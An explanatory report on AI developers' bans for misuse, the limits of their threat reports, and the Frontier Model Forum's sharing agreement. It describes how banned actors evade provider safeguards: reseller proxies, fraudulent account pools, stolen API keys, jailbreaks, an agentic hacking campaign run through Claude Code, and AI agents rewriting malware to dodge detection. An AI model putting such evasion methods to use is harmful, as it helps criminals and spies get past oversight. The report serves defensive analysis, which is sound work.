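# How AI developers share information about banned users, and whether the bans keep those users out

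## What happens when an AI developer bans an account for misuse?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, let the public use their AI models under rules that forbid hacking, fraud, covert propaganda and other misuse. A company that gives others access to a model it runs is called a provider. If a customer breaks the rules, the provider can ban the account, which ends the customer's access through it. The person or group behind the misuse is called the threat actor, or actor. After a ban, the actor may still be able to reach AI models by using other accounts, buying access from another provider or running a model on private machines.

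Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, according to *System Trust and Reporting*. In the same six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The total includes breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so it doesn't measure how many criminals or spies Anthropic found. Investigators write up and publish far fewer cases. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) counted a little over 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

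### The bans of February 2024

OpenAI's public reporting began on 14 February 2024, when it and its partner Microsoft announced action against five state-affiliated groups. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named two groups affiliated with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft already tracked more than 300 threat actors by their online identities and attack infrastructure. According to *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), it gathered data on activity from infrastructure it knew belonged to such groups and shared these leads with OpenAI, which terminated the accounts it could identify.

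The groups had used the models for fairly ordinary work: translating technical papers, fixing code, looking up organisations and drafting phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files). Forest Blizzard, an arm of Russian military intelligence, mostly researched satellite communications and radar imaging. Microsoft identified no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely.

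On the same day, Microsoft promised that whenever it found an actor using another provider's AI, it would promptly notify that provider and share relevant data so the provider could verify the finding and apply its own policies. OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse. Both companies published their posts when they announced the bans, so the posts don't cover what the five groups did afterwards.

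### How people reach a model, and what a provider can cut off

The simplest way to use a model is through an account with the provider's own app or website. The provider runs the model, so every request passes through its computers, and it also holds whatever details the customer gave at sign-up, such as an email address and payment details. Some of this information can be false. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns that OpenAI banned. Their operators used virtual private networks to hide their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

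Businesses and programmers usually connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API). Each request carries a key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. The provider can cancel the key, but it may know little about the people who use the customer's software. Some business customers also have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their exchanges, so investigators have much less to review. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked researchers evade the company's controls.

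Some customers use a model through a cloud platform, which sells access to models alongside storage and computing power. Their account is with the cloud company. Microsoft, which runs such a platform, committed in 2024 to disabling accounts, terminating services or limiting resources when an identified actor used its AI services. A developer whose model runs on another company's platform may have to rely on that company both to ban a user and to warn the developer about them.

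Unauthorised resellers are much harder to deal with. Anthropic described proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, then pass on requests from customers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The provider sees only the reseller's accounts. Other actors steal API keys. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks using only stolen keys. Software rotated among the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief from using it, but also interrupts service for a customer who at worst left the key exposed.

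A developer can't ban people from running an open-weight model on their own computers, because they can download the model's files and use them without having an account or sending requests to a provider. A company that hosts the same model for customers can ban those customers from its service.

### From the first flag to the ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the handling of misuse into five steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt and strengthen. Detection is largely automatic. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers (programs that sort content into permitted and suspect), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material. Users also report violations, and some leads come from outside groups. Anthropic first found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central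 African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

A person then reviews the flagged activity because automated systems may detect a signal without fully capturing intent, as OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety*. The reviewer can dismiss the flag or pass it on for closer examination. Developers can also take milder measures than a ban. OpenAI sends warnings for certain violations and may temporarily suspend an account if it suspects an intruder has taken it over. Anthropic can require identity verification from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail.

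In more serious cases, investigators look for other accounts that the same actor controls and group them together. They use indicators, which are pieces of data that help them recognise an actor, such as an email address, a web domain or a working habit. The conversations themselves can provide the most information. The operators of one of the Chinese campaigns asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that described how they built credible social media accounts and avoided detection. OpenAI judged from such material that the operators were likely staff of a private technology company working for provincial government clients.

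A judgement of this kind, with a stated degree of confidence, is called an attribution. The operators of the second campaign used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and OpenAI banned them even though it could not establish which institution they belonged to. A provider can close an account for breaking its rules without knowing who is behind it, and the breach it acts on may not be the one that worries it most. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a researcher for evading its regional restrictions. The researcher had used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a system for generating new ones, work with possible uses in both medicine and weapons.

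When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and the user can appeal. After a ban, the developer adjusts its defences. When a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect that kind of activity and shared technical indicators with the authorities. Developers also notify other companies in some cases, and publish reports on a few.

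Developers decide separately whether to tell the police, and that decision has its own threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account for a policy violation after its automated system flagged the account and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI considered referring the account to the police but decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent planning. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police account in WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company would refer the same account today under its revised criteria.

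### Why an account is not an actor

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's ChatGPT account, but she had a second one. The company already had a system meant to catch people who open new accounts after a ban for violent activity, yet it discovered her second account only after her name became public.

Organised actors operate on a larger scale. Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of adversarial distillation, which means training a model on outputs collected from another company's model against that company's terms. According to Anthropic, Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the second.

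Several actors can also share one account. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese developers, because the same proxy networks serve many customers. An intruder with a stolen key uses the same account as the legitimate owner. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor guide to how many actors lost access. Two accounts that share a network address or a payment card may belong to different people who bought from the same reseller. Anthropic tries to address this by tracing proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and acting against the whole organisation. This broadens the ban but makes it depend on correct attribution.

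### What a ban can lead to

A banned user may stop, return to the same provider, move elsewhere because of the ban (displacement), or continue with other models they were already using (parallel use). They can do more than one of these, for example by opening a new account with the same provider while moving some of the work to another model. Each outcome requires different evidence to establish.

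| Outcome | What one would have to observe | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The actor stops | The operation itself ends, and the actor does not reappear at any provider or on a privately run model | A pause, or a move to a place where nobody is looking |
| Return | Renewed use of the same provider after the ban, with indicators that tie it to the same actor | Another customer of the same reseller |
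| Displacement | Use of another model that starts or grows after the ban, with evidence that the ban was the reason | A move for price, quality or weaker safeguards |
| Parallel use | Use of another model that began before the ban and continues after it | Displacement, if nobody knows when the other use began |

It is hardest to establish that a banned actor has stopped, because a provider that sees no further activity may simply be unable to detect it. Outside evidence sometimes helps. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write and rewrite their articles. Anyone can check whether such sites still publish. If they do, the operation has continued after the ban, although the articles alone will seldom show which model now writes them, or whether any model does.

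A second account counts as a return only if the user began using it after the ban. Alibaba's second pool of accounts may have been in use before Anthropic banned the first, in which case Alibaba never fully lost access. Anthropic gave no dates that would settle this. O'Leary also did not say when the Tumbler Ridge killer opened her second account, but presented it as a failure of the system for catching banned users who come back, which implies that the killer opened it after the ban.

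Showing that a ban displaced users to another provider requires evidence of motive as well as timing, and providers occasionally have it. Anthropic watched employees of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, give up on extracting hacking skills from its Fable model and turn to Claude Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another American company, expressly because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. If Anthropic had happened to ban some of their accounts that same week, and the employees had not revealed their reasons, the switch would have looked exactly like displacement by a ban, even though a safeguard caused it.

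OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that actors may use different models at different points in their work, so a ban by one provider does not by itself end their use of the others. A Chinese app studio that Anthropic banned had run more than 20 dating apps, on which over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a smaller model from another developer suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps convincing, and an image model produced profile pictures. Continuing to use the other two models for the same jobs after the ban would be parallel use, while giving Claude's job to one of them would be displacement. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers concerned. To distinguish parallel use from displacement, they would need records of what the studio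 asked their models to do before and after the ban.

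## What do the published threat reports disclose, and what do they leave out?

Outsiders learn about banned actors mostly from threat reports, in which a provider describes misuse it found and the accounts it banned. The provider chooses which cases to include, how much detail to give and when to publish, and outsiders cannot inspect the accounts. This limits what the reports can show about whether bans work.

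### Who publishes, and how often

OpenAI has the longest record. It made its first announcement in February 2024, then published reports in May and October 2024, in February, June and October 2025, and in February 2026. Most of these reports covered several cases. Later in 2026 it published more often, usually on a narrower subject. In early August it disclosed a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT to lure*. It published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) on 25 August, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October, and a note on adversarial distillation on 20 November, the last reported in OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

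Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, a statistical study in June 2026, and a long collection of cases in September 2026.

Google and Microsoft already track hacking groups as part of their business. In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, which sorted the misuse of its Gemini model by the country behind each group. Google judged that the groups worked faster with Gemini but gained no new capabilities. A second report, in November 2025, covered malware that queries AI models while it runs. Microsoft's post of February 2024 proposed categories for the ways hackers use language models, and OpenAI used them to sort its own hacking cases in October 2025. Some of Microsoft's later findings appear in its general security reporting. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described hackers who took over hotel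 Wi-Fi to deliver malware, and Anthropic later reported that a Russian espionage actor had used the same method while running much of its work through Claude.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have no publicly known series of comparable threat reports. Anthropic made accusations against the three Chinese companies in its September 2026 report. If an actor banned by OpenAI moves to a service run by one of these four companies, there may never be a public report of it.

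OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most material on bans, and their formats differ in several ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Several cases at a time, every four months or so, until early 2026; shorter and more frequent reports since | Three reports in 2025, two publications in 2026 |
| Harms covered | Mostly influence operations, scams, hacking and state surveillance | The same four, plus biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation |
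| Choice of cases | A selection, with no rule given | The most notable and novel |
| Public indicators | Mostly names of fake brands, websites and social media accounts | In September 2026, also network addresses, domains and malware names |
| Confidence | Graded words such as "likely" and "very likely" | Graded words, with a numbered label for each actor |
| Impact | Breakout Scale for influence operations, description for the rest | Breakout Scale for influence operations, a score from 0 to 100 in the June 2026 study |

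### How a case gets into a report

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors include suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Nine of the cases are influence operations from places including Russia, Iran, Turkey and South Asia. The actors used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos-class models apart from one case of distillation.

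The distillation cases are much larger than the others. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of collecting Claude's outputs since February 2026. At its peak, the operation linked to Alibaba had nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic warned readers that these cases "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's October 2025 report described several users apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, one of whom wanted a proposal for a system to track the travel of people classed as Uyghur-related. OpenAI similarly called these cases a selection of its disruptions and a limited snapshot, but it did not explain how it had selected them.

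A campaign evidently does not need to have had much impact to appear in a threat report. In June 2026, OpenAI devoted a whole report to two Chinese campaigns that had attracted almost no attention from real people. One criticised the building of American data centres, on which OpenAI's business depends. Accounts tied to the other spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI argued that the campaigns mattered because they revealed which messages Chinese operators were testing. That is a fair reason to publish, but OpenAI was also a target of the activity it was assessing.

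Developers can also report only the cases they find, and careless actors are easier to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes workers at a Cambodian romance scam who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The Russian operators in the August 2026 case wrote their instructions in Russian while asking ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. An actor who avoids these mistakes, splits work among unconnected accounts and asks only for innocent-looking pieces of code may never appear in a report. OpenAI has acknowledged that much of the activity it sees falls into a grey zone, where translating a text or fixing a script could serve either an honest user or a criminal.

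When banned actors return, the ones a provider recognises are likely to be those who changed their habits least. The cases in the reports therefore overrepresent clumsy returns and are weak evidence of how often careful actors get back in.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to look beyond individual cases by analysing 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. They left out other accounts banned for the same kind of misuse that year if there wasn't enough detail about what the user had done.

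They summarized each account's activity and picked out the techniques each summary mentioned. They then matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods grouped under 14 broad goals, such as reconnaissance or stealing data. This yielded 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the actor appears, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. They chose addition so that incomplete cases would still score above zero, such as a novice who accidentally builds a working computer worm without harmful intent, or a malware author with no known victim. As a result, the score measures how worrying a case looks,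 not whether an attack will succeed.

Most of the users were preparing for attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, usually malware. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network the hacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

These figures show that someone who read only the case reports, which are selective, would mistake exceptional users for typical ones. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that AI had directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the hacking operations the report described. In the study, live work inside a victim's network was rare, though the study covers a mostly earlier period and counts something slightly different.

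The share of actors in the study rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers do more sophisticated work, and said that the number of actors using AI for hacking was growing. They acknowledged that better detection may have contributed.

The share of riskier accounts in a sample can rise even if the number of dangerous actors doesn't. Suppose a sample contains 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones in the first half of a year. If the second half has 100 riskier accounts and only 80 low-risk ones, the riskier share rises from 33% to 56%. The number of low-risk accounts could fall because investigators spent less time on minor cases, or because they wrote detailed summaries only for serious ones.

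Some further evidence supports a real change. Searching for accounts inside a victim's system became 8.9% more frequent in the second half, and automated data theft 6.2% more frequent, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This fits a move from preparation to live attacks. However, the same investigators selected and described the accounts behind these numbers, so a change in their attention could affect both results.

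The study also refers to 832 accounts in some places and 832 actors in others. If one group held ten of the accounts, it would be counted ten times. The data is anonymised, which protects the people concerned but prevents other researchers from checking for such duplicates or comparing the accounts with those banned elsewhere. The study doesn't follow any account holder past the ban.

### Indicators, and the complaint about GTG-1002

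A security team reading a threat report usually wants indicators it can search for in its own records, such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. A match means the same attacker may have been inside its network.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by an actor it labelled GTG-1002 and suspected of working for a state. The actor had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out large parts of its break-ins with little human help. Security researchers complained that the report gave defenders too few indicators. As a result, organisations that feared they had been targets could not search for traces of the campaign, and independent researchers could not compare it with the work of hacking groups they already knew. Anthropic's own account remained the main evidence for its claim that the campaign was something new.

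Anthropic's later study, by Guru and colleagues, supplies some of the missing detail. It reports that GTG-1002 compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The actor ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and connected open-source testing tools to the model so that Claude could choose the next step and run commands as well as suggest them. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100.

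The study also makes an argument that could partly answer the critics. GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued techniques, compared with 16 for the typical actor, but dozens of medium-risk actors had similar profiles and some low-risk ones used more than 30. The campaign stood out because of how the software chained ordinary steps together, and the catalogue has no entry for that. A list of techniques would therefore have missed what was new about the campaign.

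This explains why conventional indicators could not show what was new about the campaign, but it only partly answers the complaint. Even if the tools were ordinary, a ministry needs an address or a domain to check whether GTG-1002 entered its network. Anthropic says it regularly shares technical indicators and findings with partners in government and industry. Organisations that aren't among those partners still have to trust that someone will warn them.

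By September 2026, Anthropic had changed its practice. Its report has sections for the internet addresses and domains that attackers used, where they moved stolen data, and the identifiers of their Telegram groups. It also names malware families and gives several suspects' online aliases. Defenders can search for much of this directly.

Such lists go out of date, though, and AI may speed this up. The Russian espionage actor in the same report had built a system in which AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected, then placed it on disposable servers. Because the file changed with each rewrite, a published fingerprint of one version would have been of little use against the next.

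OpenAI generally shares technical indicators only with its partners. In one hacking case from October 2025, it found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that outside researchers had reportedly tied to phishing messages. It reported the match but didn't publish the address. OpenAI is more open about influence operations, whose websites and social media accounts are public anyway. In August 2026, it named the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that accounts in Russia had promoted. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website, as any reader could, and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere.

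Public detail of this kind can also help other providers. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation, OpenAI linked it to an actor that OpenAI had banned, and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting with making the link possible.

### How sure the companies are, and how they rate impact

OpenAI says a scam centre was "highly likely" in Myanmar, another scam "very likely" originated in Nigeria, and a Chinese network was "potentially affiliated" with an influence operation. The reports don't attach probabilities to these terms, so a reader can't tell how much stronger "highly likely" is than "likely", or whether Anthropic's "suspected" means less confidence than either.

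The reports are often very cautious about attribution. OpenAI declined to attribute a group of banned Korean-language accounts to North Korea, although their language, working hours and subjects fitted what security firms know about North Korean hackers. The accounts also overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had described. The wording can be less careful in the parts people are most likely to read. The opening of the August 2026 report describes accounts "originating in Russia", while the section on the actor says they "very likely" originated there.

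Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution. Nimmo is also the first-named author on OpenAI's October 2025 report. The scale has six categories and measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts its operators control. Category One activity stays on one platform and finds no wider audience. Category Two activity appears on several platforms but fails to reach real communities, and Category Three activity shows some signs of having reached them.

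Higher ratings require wider reach. Anthropic put the Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day and local news outlets carried it. In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America at Five and an Iranian one at Four. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026) reported that these were the first influence campaigns OpenAI considered high-impact. The Iranian operators had placed or syndicated nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets under seven invented bylines, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

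The Russian operation set up a fake research centre and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI gave it a Five because there was evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly as a result. Some of the other evidence about its reach came from the operators' internal reports, which are doubtful because, as CNA notes, the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even where they had played no part. OpenAI could not corroborate all of the operators' claims. It did not disclose how many accounts it banned or who was ultimately behind them.

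Outside researchers can correct a rating if the report gives enough detail to check it. In October 2024, OpenAI placed a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, mainly because it seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

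Even an accurate rating covers the whole operation, including the parts that did not use the model its users were banned from. The International Burke Institute was rated at the lower end of Three, largely because of Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, although ChatGPT had not generated the articles on its website. In another case, OpenAI found that some posts written by ChatGPT gained tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch gained almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. An operation could therefore score highly and lose very little when OpenAI bans its ChatGPT accounts.

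Scams have no equivalent scale. OpenAI's evidence on the romance scam in Cambodia came mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested that they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI said it could not verify this, yet in the same report it described the operation as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". There was better outside evidence for a second scam, in which fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover lost money, because the FBI had issued a public warning about it.

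OpenAI and Anthropic assess hacking cases by different standards. In its October 2025 cases, OpenAI asked whether its models had given attackers abilities they could not have found elsewhere, and found no evidence of this. Anthropic asks how much faster, more widely or more deeply an attacker could work with AI. The same case could look minor by OpenAI's standard and serious by Anthropic's, so their reports can't be combined into a single measure of harm.

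### Why counting bans does not give a rate

OpenAI reported over 40 networks in the 20 months from February 2024 to October 2025, or about two a month. The count includes only the networks it chose to report, so it might have been higher if the company had doubled its publishing staff, even with the same amount of misuse.

Networks also vary widely in size. In February 2026, OpenAI described a single ChatGPT account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement. The user's work reports pointed to an influence effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. By contrast, OKdiario reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week over attempts to copy its models. One week of these actions can involve more accounts than Anthropic's whole study of hackers, but perhaps only a few organisations.

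Readers cannot calculate a rate of misuse from threat reports, which give neither the number of actors who misuse a model, including those nobody has caught, nor the number of people who use it. OpenAI published one comparison in October 2025, when it estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it to commit them, but it gave no method or underlying numbers. The comparison also does not measure harm, since one successful fraud can cost a victim far more than a correct warning saves someone who would not have paid anyway.

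Return rates are also hard to measure because a provider can count only the returns it recognises. Suppose two companies each ban 1,000 actors and 300 come back to each, but the first company recognises 60 of them and the second 240. Their apparent return rates are 6% and 24%, so the company with the better investigators appears to have the less effective bans. Similarly, a fall in recognised returns could mean that fewer actors are coming back or that they are hiding better.

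Displacement is even harder to measure, because it takes records from more than one provider and reports often leave out even the date of a ban. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had "recently" banned the accounts promoting the Burke Institute, which is too vague to compare the operation's output before and after. Neither company can see what happens to an actor's work once it leaves its service, and Anthropic relies on public reporting and data from other platforms to find out. Journalists provided this information in at least one case, when the Philippine news site Philstar found that some of a Chinese influence network was still active on X after OpenAI had banned the network's ChatGPT accounts.

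Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a count of banned actors who came back. OpenAI described the renewed Stop News activity as recidivist, but did not say how many of the other networks it banned had returned or how long it had watched for them. Anthropic's half-yearly totals cover bans, appeals and reversals, but do not separate out users it had banned before. To make returns measurable, a provider would have to track all the actors it banned in a given period for a fixed time and publish how many it linked to new accounts. It would also need to estimate how many returns it had missed, for instance by having testers try to return after a ban and counting how often its systems caught them.

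## How do AI developers pass misuse information to one another?

Following a banned actor from one provider to the next requires comparing different companies' records. Developers exchange some information privately, and six of them have a standing agreement to do so through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit. Developers also contact one another directly, draw on the work of security companies and talk to governments. Much more is known about the rules of these channels than about the information shared through them.

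### The agreement of March 2025

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. One of its founding tasks was to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. It began with material that members had already published. Anthropic had described several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and OpenAI had published its threat reports. The FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies about both.

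On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information specific to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The FMF had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The FMF's public descriptions of the agreement are summaries, so outsiders have to infer some of its limits.

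The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards or interfere with how it works, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). The second is threats "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models". The FMF's examples are potential threat actors, methods of attack and cyber-threat indicators. The third is capabilities of concern, which are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

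Details about a banned actor would normally count as information about a threat. If the actor had found a new jailbreak, a member could also share it as a vulnerability without identifying the actor.

The agreement also limits how members may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. One is improving threat detection, which includes "threat actor profiling" and developing indicators of compromise, the traces that show an attacker has been inside a system. Another is improving systems that detect unauthorised access and potential misuse. Others include testing models, strengthening safeguards, planning for incidents and doing safety research.

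Closing accounts isn't on the list. A member that found one of the shared email addresses among its own customers could probably still ban the account, because profiling actors would have little point if nobody could act on the profiles, but the public summary doesn't settle this. It does make clear that members may not use the information commercially, for instance to find out which customers a competitor has turned away.

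The FMF restricts this sharing to its members, which excludes xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The published summaries do not prohibit a member from telling these companies about its own findings, but it would have to do so outside the agreement.

### Does the agreement cover fraud and propaganda?

The FMF defines a threat by what someone does to a model, but much of the misuse in threat reports harms only people. For example, a romance scammer who opens a ChatGPT account and asks for translations deceives his victims without breaking into ChatGPT or tampering with it. On a narrow reading, OpenAI could not share his details through the FMF.

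A broader reading would treat access as unauthorised whenever a provider's rules forbid it. The agreement would then cover people who hide their location because the provider doesn't serve their country, and people who open new accounts after a ban. A scammer who wasn't covered when he first signed up could therefore be covered when he returns after a ban.

The FMF's statements about the agreement's purpose suggest a narrow scope. In 2025, it described the sharing as "narrowly scoped" and intended for key risks to national security and public safety, "including" CBRN and advanced cyber threats, which leaves room for other risks. In May 2026, however, the FMF explained that it had chosen risks that are difficult to handle through existing channels for more general AI. Its examples don't include fraud or propaganda, and social media companies, banks and the police already have ways of exchanging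 information about both.

The FMF's early briefings are limited evidence to the contrary. They drew on OpenAI's threat reports, which covered influence operations as well as hacking, but those reports were already public and the briefings took place before the agreement.

The FMF hasn't published decisions on individual cases. The table applies its wording to five cases described earlier.

| Case | Unauthorised access to a model, or manipulation of it? | CBRN or advanced cyber risk? |
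|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, the suspected state espionage campaign that used Claude Code | Likely, if the actor had to deceive the model or get around its safeguards | Yes |
| Hacktivist who used only stolen API keys | Yes | Unclear |
| Researcher who evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions to work on venom toxins | Yes, if breaking a regional rule counts | Possibly, since the work could have uses in weapons |
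| Chinese propaganda operators who hid their location from OpenAI | Yes, if breaking a regional rule counts | No |
| Workers at a Cambodian romance scam | Only if any breach of the terms counts | No |

The agreement can reasonably be read to cover the first three cases. It covers the propaganda case only under the broad reading of "unauthorized", and the romance scam only under an even broader one. Ordinary fraud and influence operations therefore probably fall outside the agreement unless they involve something like a stolen key or a new jailbreak. These two kinds of misuse make up a large part of the misuse OpenAI reports publicly.

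### What the members have shared

In February 2026, almost a year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported that its members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers. Its *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning requests that could serve a legitimate purpose or an attack.

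All of these examples concern methods. Sharing information about methods can hamper a banned actor even if nobody recognises them. Suppose Anthropic bans a hacker and tells OpenAI which jailbreak he used. If OpenAI then trains its model to resist that jailbreak, it will no longer work on ChatGPT for him or anyone else, even though OpenAI doesn't know who he is. But this training does nothing about actors who never needed a jailbreak, such as the many who ask only for translations or ordinary code.

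The update gives no example of members sharing information about a particular actor. It refers generally to the exchange of "threat related information", which could include information about actors. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and wrote that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not describe the improvements or give figures. Both accounts come from the Forum, which runs the scheme, and no outsider has published a check on them.

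Several facts that would show whether the agreement affects banned actors remain private:

- how many items the members have shared, and how many of those concerned actors
- whether they exchange account identifiers, such as email addresses or payment details
- how long a warning takes to arrive
- whether any member has banned an account because of information from another

The term "cyber-threat indicators" could include a customer's email address, or it could mean only things like the address of a server that sends out malware.

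There are good reasons to keep individual cases confidential. For example, an actor who learned that a provider had recognised him by his payment card would use a different card next time. Yearly totals would reveal much less, but the FMF has not published those either. A small total would not necessarily mean that the scheme had failed. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the FMF's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that channels for frontier AI risks should prioritise meaningful information over volume. A few warnings about dangerous actors could be more useful than thousands about petty ones, but outsiders can't tell whether members have exchanged even a few.

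In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also announced a pilot of voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI developers. In May, it repeated that it was working on expansion. As of 10 September 2026, a list of publications on its website included neither results from the pilot nor a later progress update.

Adding members would matter most for displacement, since the agreement doesn't currently cover an actor who leaves ChatGPT for a non-member's model. It could also make existing members more cautious about sharing. The FMF argues in its May 2026 brief that this kind of sharing depends heavily on trust, and that its value falls quickly if companies fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. For the same reason, the FMF wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, where a company must notify an authority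 of a particular event. If warning another company automatically triggered a legal duty to report, companies might send fewer warnings.

### Sharing about distillation

Developers now also share information about adversarial distillation through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The FMF's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes it from authorised distillation, which developers use to pass a large model's abilities on to a smaller, cheaper one.

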